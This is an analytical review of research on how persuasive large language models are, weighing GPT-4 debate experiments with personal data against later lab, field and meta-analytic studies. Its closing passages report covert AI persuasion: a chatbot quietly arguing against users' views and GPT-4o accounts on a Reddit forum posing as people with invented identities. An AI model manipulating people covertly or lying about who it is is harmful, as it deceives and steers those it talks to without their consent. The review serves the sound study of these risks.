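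The central estimates do conflict. An increase of 48.7% in the odds corresponds to about 6 points on a 100-point scale, far above anything in the large study of conversations. Salvi and colleagues' small study and the much larger one are both consistent with a small effect, so a small effect is more likely. The estimate from Salvi and colleagues is probably too high, and giving GPT-4 those six facts may have made it only slightly more persuasive.

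Yazan and colleagues describe a similar case in research by Lin and colleagues, who ran three experiments on political persuasion. When Lin and colleagues analyzed the conversations afterwards, personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment with a group that received answers that weren't personalized, and found no significant difference.

Differences in design could still explain part of the gap. Conversations in the large study were longer, so a model could try many arguments and get feedback on which ones worked. GPT-4 had only a sentence or two per stage and had to choose its points before it had much information about its opponent's views. Personal data might be more useful under that limit, because a badly chosen argument uses up most of the reply. None of these studies tested this by varying the length of the replies.

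## Whether the comparison with humans was fair and how far it carries

The 81.2% figure depends partly on how well the human debaters argued. GPT-4 would look more persuasive next to people who argued badly, and several features of the experiment could have made them do so. Salvi and colleagues name four limitations: the randomly assigned sides, the rigid debate format, the time limits and the use of paid online participants. They answer the objection about assigned sides with data and largely concede the other three.

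### Arguing for a side one does not hold

Many human debaters had to defend a position they rejected, and they may have argued halfheartedly. That would weaken the human baseline without affecting GPT-4.

The researchers checked in two ways whether the opponent's own opinion affected the result. They added the opponent's first rating to their model and found no significant effect (P = 0.22). They also repeated the main analysis using only opponents who argued for the side they already favored. Against these opponents, the advantage of personalized GPT-4 was +122.8%, with a confidence interval from +6.2% to +367.3% (P = 0.03).

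If GPT-4 led because the human debaters were insincere, its lead over people who meant what they wrote should have been smaller. The estimated lead was larger instead, which is modest evidence against the objection. The standard error is about twice that of the main result, and the interval includes a lead of only 6%, so sincere debaters could have been a good deal more persuasive than insincere ones without this analysis revealing it. Salvi and colleagues take the result as a sign that people can play an assigned role very credibly, but they say the small sample calls for further work.

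Assigning sides at random causes a second problem, because some of the participants whose opinions the researchers measured had to argue against their own views. If a participant rates free public college 4, argues against it, and then rates it 5, the statistical model counts this as movement toward the opponent, although the opponent only strengthened a view the participant already held. A participant might also drift away from their own view while writing against it, then return to it after reading the opponent's case. The two ratings would show no change, but this participant would finish closer to the opponent than someone who drifted and did not return.

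The 81.2% figure combines changing the minds of people who disagreed and strengthening the views of people who already agreed. The statistical model adjusts for each person's starting score but estimates a single effect of GPT-4 for everyone. Worries about AI persuasion mostly concern people who disagreed at the start, and Salvi and colleagues recommend that future studies pair people who actually hold opposing views.

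### Crowd workers against the clock

The human debaters were Prolific participants with no special training, who earned the same fee whether or not they persuaded anyone. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that limiting each stage to three or four minutes may have made people less creative and less persuasive. They suggest testing GPT-4 against competitive debaters, campaigners and professional communicators.

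The human debaters were untrained and in a hurry, but so are strangers who argue on social media, so they were realistic opponents for GPT-4. The weak baseline doesn't undermine the finding, but it does narrow it, because the experiment is not evidence that GPT-4 would beat people who are good at persuasion. GPT-4 was also handicapped, since it could write only a sentence or two per stage.

The objection most weakens the comparison with people who had personal data. Salvi et al. call that condition "human-based microtargeting", but an amateur who sees six facts about a stranger and has four minutes to write is a poor stand-in for a political campaign, which prepares tailored messages in advance and can test them.

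### Recognizing GPT-4

About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly said afterwards that their opponent was an AI. Those who debated a person guessed correctly 52.0% of the time, no better than chance. Participants who thought they had faced an AI, rightly or wrongly, had 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than those who thought they had faced a human (confidence interval +3.0% to +83.3%, P = 0.03).

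Part of GPT-4's advantage could therefore come from participants' belief that they were debating an AI rather than from its arguments. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to concede a point when their opponent is not a person. But participants guessed what their opponent was after the debate, so someone impressed by a well-written argument might also have concluded from it that the opponent was an AI. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the correlation cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

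When Salvi et al. controlled for participants' beliefs about whether their opponent was a human or an AI, the advantage of personalized GPT-4 fell only from +81.2% to +70.2% (confidence interval +17.8% to +146.0%). They concluded that the effect had more to do with GPT-4's ability to produce better arguments than with those beliefs. The small drop supports this conclusion, but the debate itself shaped the beliefs, and controlling for something the treatment has influenced can distort an estimate in either direction.

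A better test is to vary whether people believe they are talking to an AI and keep the arguments the same. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person. In both cases, an LLM wrote the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial position. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI's position is fixed, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. People who don't argue also don't come up with new reasons for their own view.

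This mechanism could have helped GPT-4, since most of its opponents recognized it as an AI, but it was probably weaker in the debates than in ordinary chat. Tomaino reports that the AI's advantage shrank when participants had an explicit goal of persuading their partner, and Salvi and colleagues gave all their participants that goal. The format also required everyone to write an opening case and a rebuttal, so nobody could only listen.

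Evidence is mixed on whether labelling a message's source affects how persuasive it is. *Can ChatGPT change your mind?*, published in Tech Policy Press, reports that believing a message came from ChatGPT did not change its effect, while believing it came from a human expert increased it.

### The sample and the setting

The experiment tested one model, in English, on people in the United States, mostly on American political questions. The debates were anonymous and followed a fixed order that online arguments rarely have. Salvi and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and leave open how persuasive GPT-4 would be in natural discussions.

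Outside experts disagreed about how much these limits matter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School said the mechanisms would extend to countries such as Spain, which also has a polarized public and a large online population. David Losada, a computer scientist at the research center CiTIUS, called the sample biased, asked for tests in other languages and with people from more diverse places, and doubted that a real persuader could always find out someone's ethnicity or politics. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia wanted tests of other models and of the more common situation in which a chatbot collects information about its user as they talk.

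Losada and Curto are right that these matters need testing. Carrasco-Farré may be right about Spain, but the experiment doesn't directly support his claim. He and Losada commented in May 2025, more than a year before the correction, and both treated the benefit of personal data as established.

A more serious limit is that participants gave their second rating straight after the debate, and Salvi and colleagues never contacted them again. The experiment therefore can't establish whether any change of mind lasted even a day. It also can't rule out that some people changed their rating out of politeness, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

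### Later contests with stronger humans

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against the kinds of experts that the GPT-4 experiment lacked. They posted the study in June and added a long-term follow-up in November. Its four preregistered experiments include 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, a persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Participants did not have to defend a side, so changes in their ratings are easier to interpret than those in the GPT-4 debates.

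The human persuaders included ordinary Prolific participants, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and world championship debaters. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations each and competed for £1,000 bonuses. For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI models were much newer than GPT-4 and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

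The AI systems were more persuasive than the humans in every comparison. In the first two experiments, they moved people 13.9 points further than a conversation on a neutral subject did. The debaters moved people 6.0 points less than the AI, and the canvassers 5.9 points less (confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). A coaching tool then narrowed the debaters' gap to 4.1 points by letting them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans.

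The fourth experiment measured real behavior, though with very little money at stake. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Newer models outperformed champion debaters, so their lead evidently does not depend on facing amateurs. The contest still favored the AI in some ways. The human debaters could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge may have slowed them down. The debaters were also strangers to the participants, and a trusted friend or doctor might be more persuasive.

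None of this shows that the GPT-4 of 2023 would have beaten experts. Evidence from a model released in 2024 suggests that the contest would have been closer. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters, with five people judging each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth of 21 on average score. Judges generally rated it higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but equal to them on most matters of substance, including how convincing it was.

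*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates, and also found almost no average difference between LLMs and humans (0.02 standard deviations, P = 0.53). That average is hard to use because the studies differed a great deal. Four of the seven tested single messages, and three of those four used versions of GPT-3. About 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Together, the choice of LLM, the subject and whether people could reply accounted for most of the variation, but a statistical model with several factors can fit only twelve estimates well by luck.

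### Two explanations for the advantage

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to how much information it supplied. To test this, they ran a version of the AI that wrote about as briefly and slowly as the debaters.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
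| Champion debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. Once the researchers adjusted for it, the remaining difference between AI and humans was not significant. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The experiment with the restricted AI is good evidence that speed and length matter, but the evidence that factual claims matter is correlational.

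The amount GPT-4 wrote cannot explain its advantage in the earlier debates. It wrote at most a few sentences in total, less than its human opponents, and the stages were timed, so replying quickly did not let it send more messages. Salvi and colleagues point instead to the quality of its arguments and how it chose points for each person.

The two studies conflict less than this suggests. The closest match to the restricted AI is GPT-4 without personal data, since the later study did not rely on tailoring either. In that condition, GPT-4's estimated lead over ordinary people was 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Both sets of results fit the possibility that a model has little or no advantage when it writes as little as a person does. GPT-4 might also have made more factual claims per sentence than its opponents did. Counting the claims in the published debates, as Hackenburg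 and colleagues did in theirs, would test this.

The instruction to be brief may have made GPT-4 less persuasive. If more information persuades people, GPT-4 would probably have had a larger lead if it had been allowed to write several paragraphs, and the experiment would then understate how persuasive it could be in an ordinary chat window.

### From the laboratory to real life

Lasting influence is harder to achieve than a shift in the rating at the end of a session. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's lead had shrunk from about 5.6 points to 1.5. Its small remaining effect is unlikely to be mere politeness toward the researchers,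 since it lasted for months. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

Some effects have appeared in real election campaigns. David Rand told Scientific American that chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved more than 2,000 American adults by a couple of percentage points, more than one would expect from a campaign video. The participants had agreed to the conversation, however. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part for an AI system, while getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who estimate that, including the cost of reaching voters, LLMs cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter and traditional campaigning costs $100. That would make AI cheaper but not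 transformative.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the laboratory results do not carry over to the real world. Campaigns and intelligence agencies can use these models, he reasons, so if the models were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, their effects should be visible by now. This is a fair argument against very large effects but a weaker one against modest effects, because a shift of a point or two is hard to detect in an election and covert persuaders do not publish their results.

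Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

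The debates with GPT-4 resemble the open conversation, because participants had accepted payment to argue about a set question for ten minutes. Few people give a chatbot that opportunity on a policy they don't care to discuss. Kalla's result is a good reason not to apply the 81.2% figure to everyday chatbot use. But it concerns one policy and a chatbot that had to wait for the subject to come up. It does not cover accounts that pose as people and join arguments already under way, which are closer to what Robert West warned about.

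Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the GPT-4o accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. Some of the posts used invented identities, including that of a rape victim, so the ranking partly measures how well lies work. Linch considers the test unethical but more realistic because of the lies, since malicious persuaders would lie too. Even so, Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is apparent in the world, and places current systems between an average person and an average professional. Persuasion was also easier on this forum than on most of the internet because its users had come there to have their minds changed.
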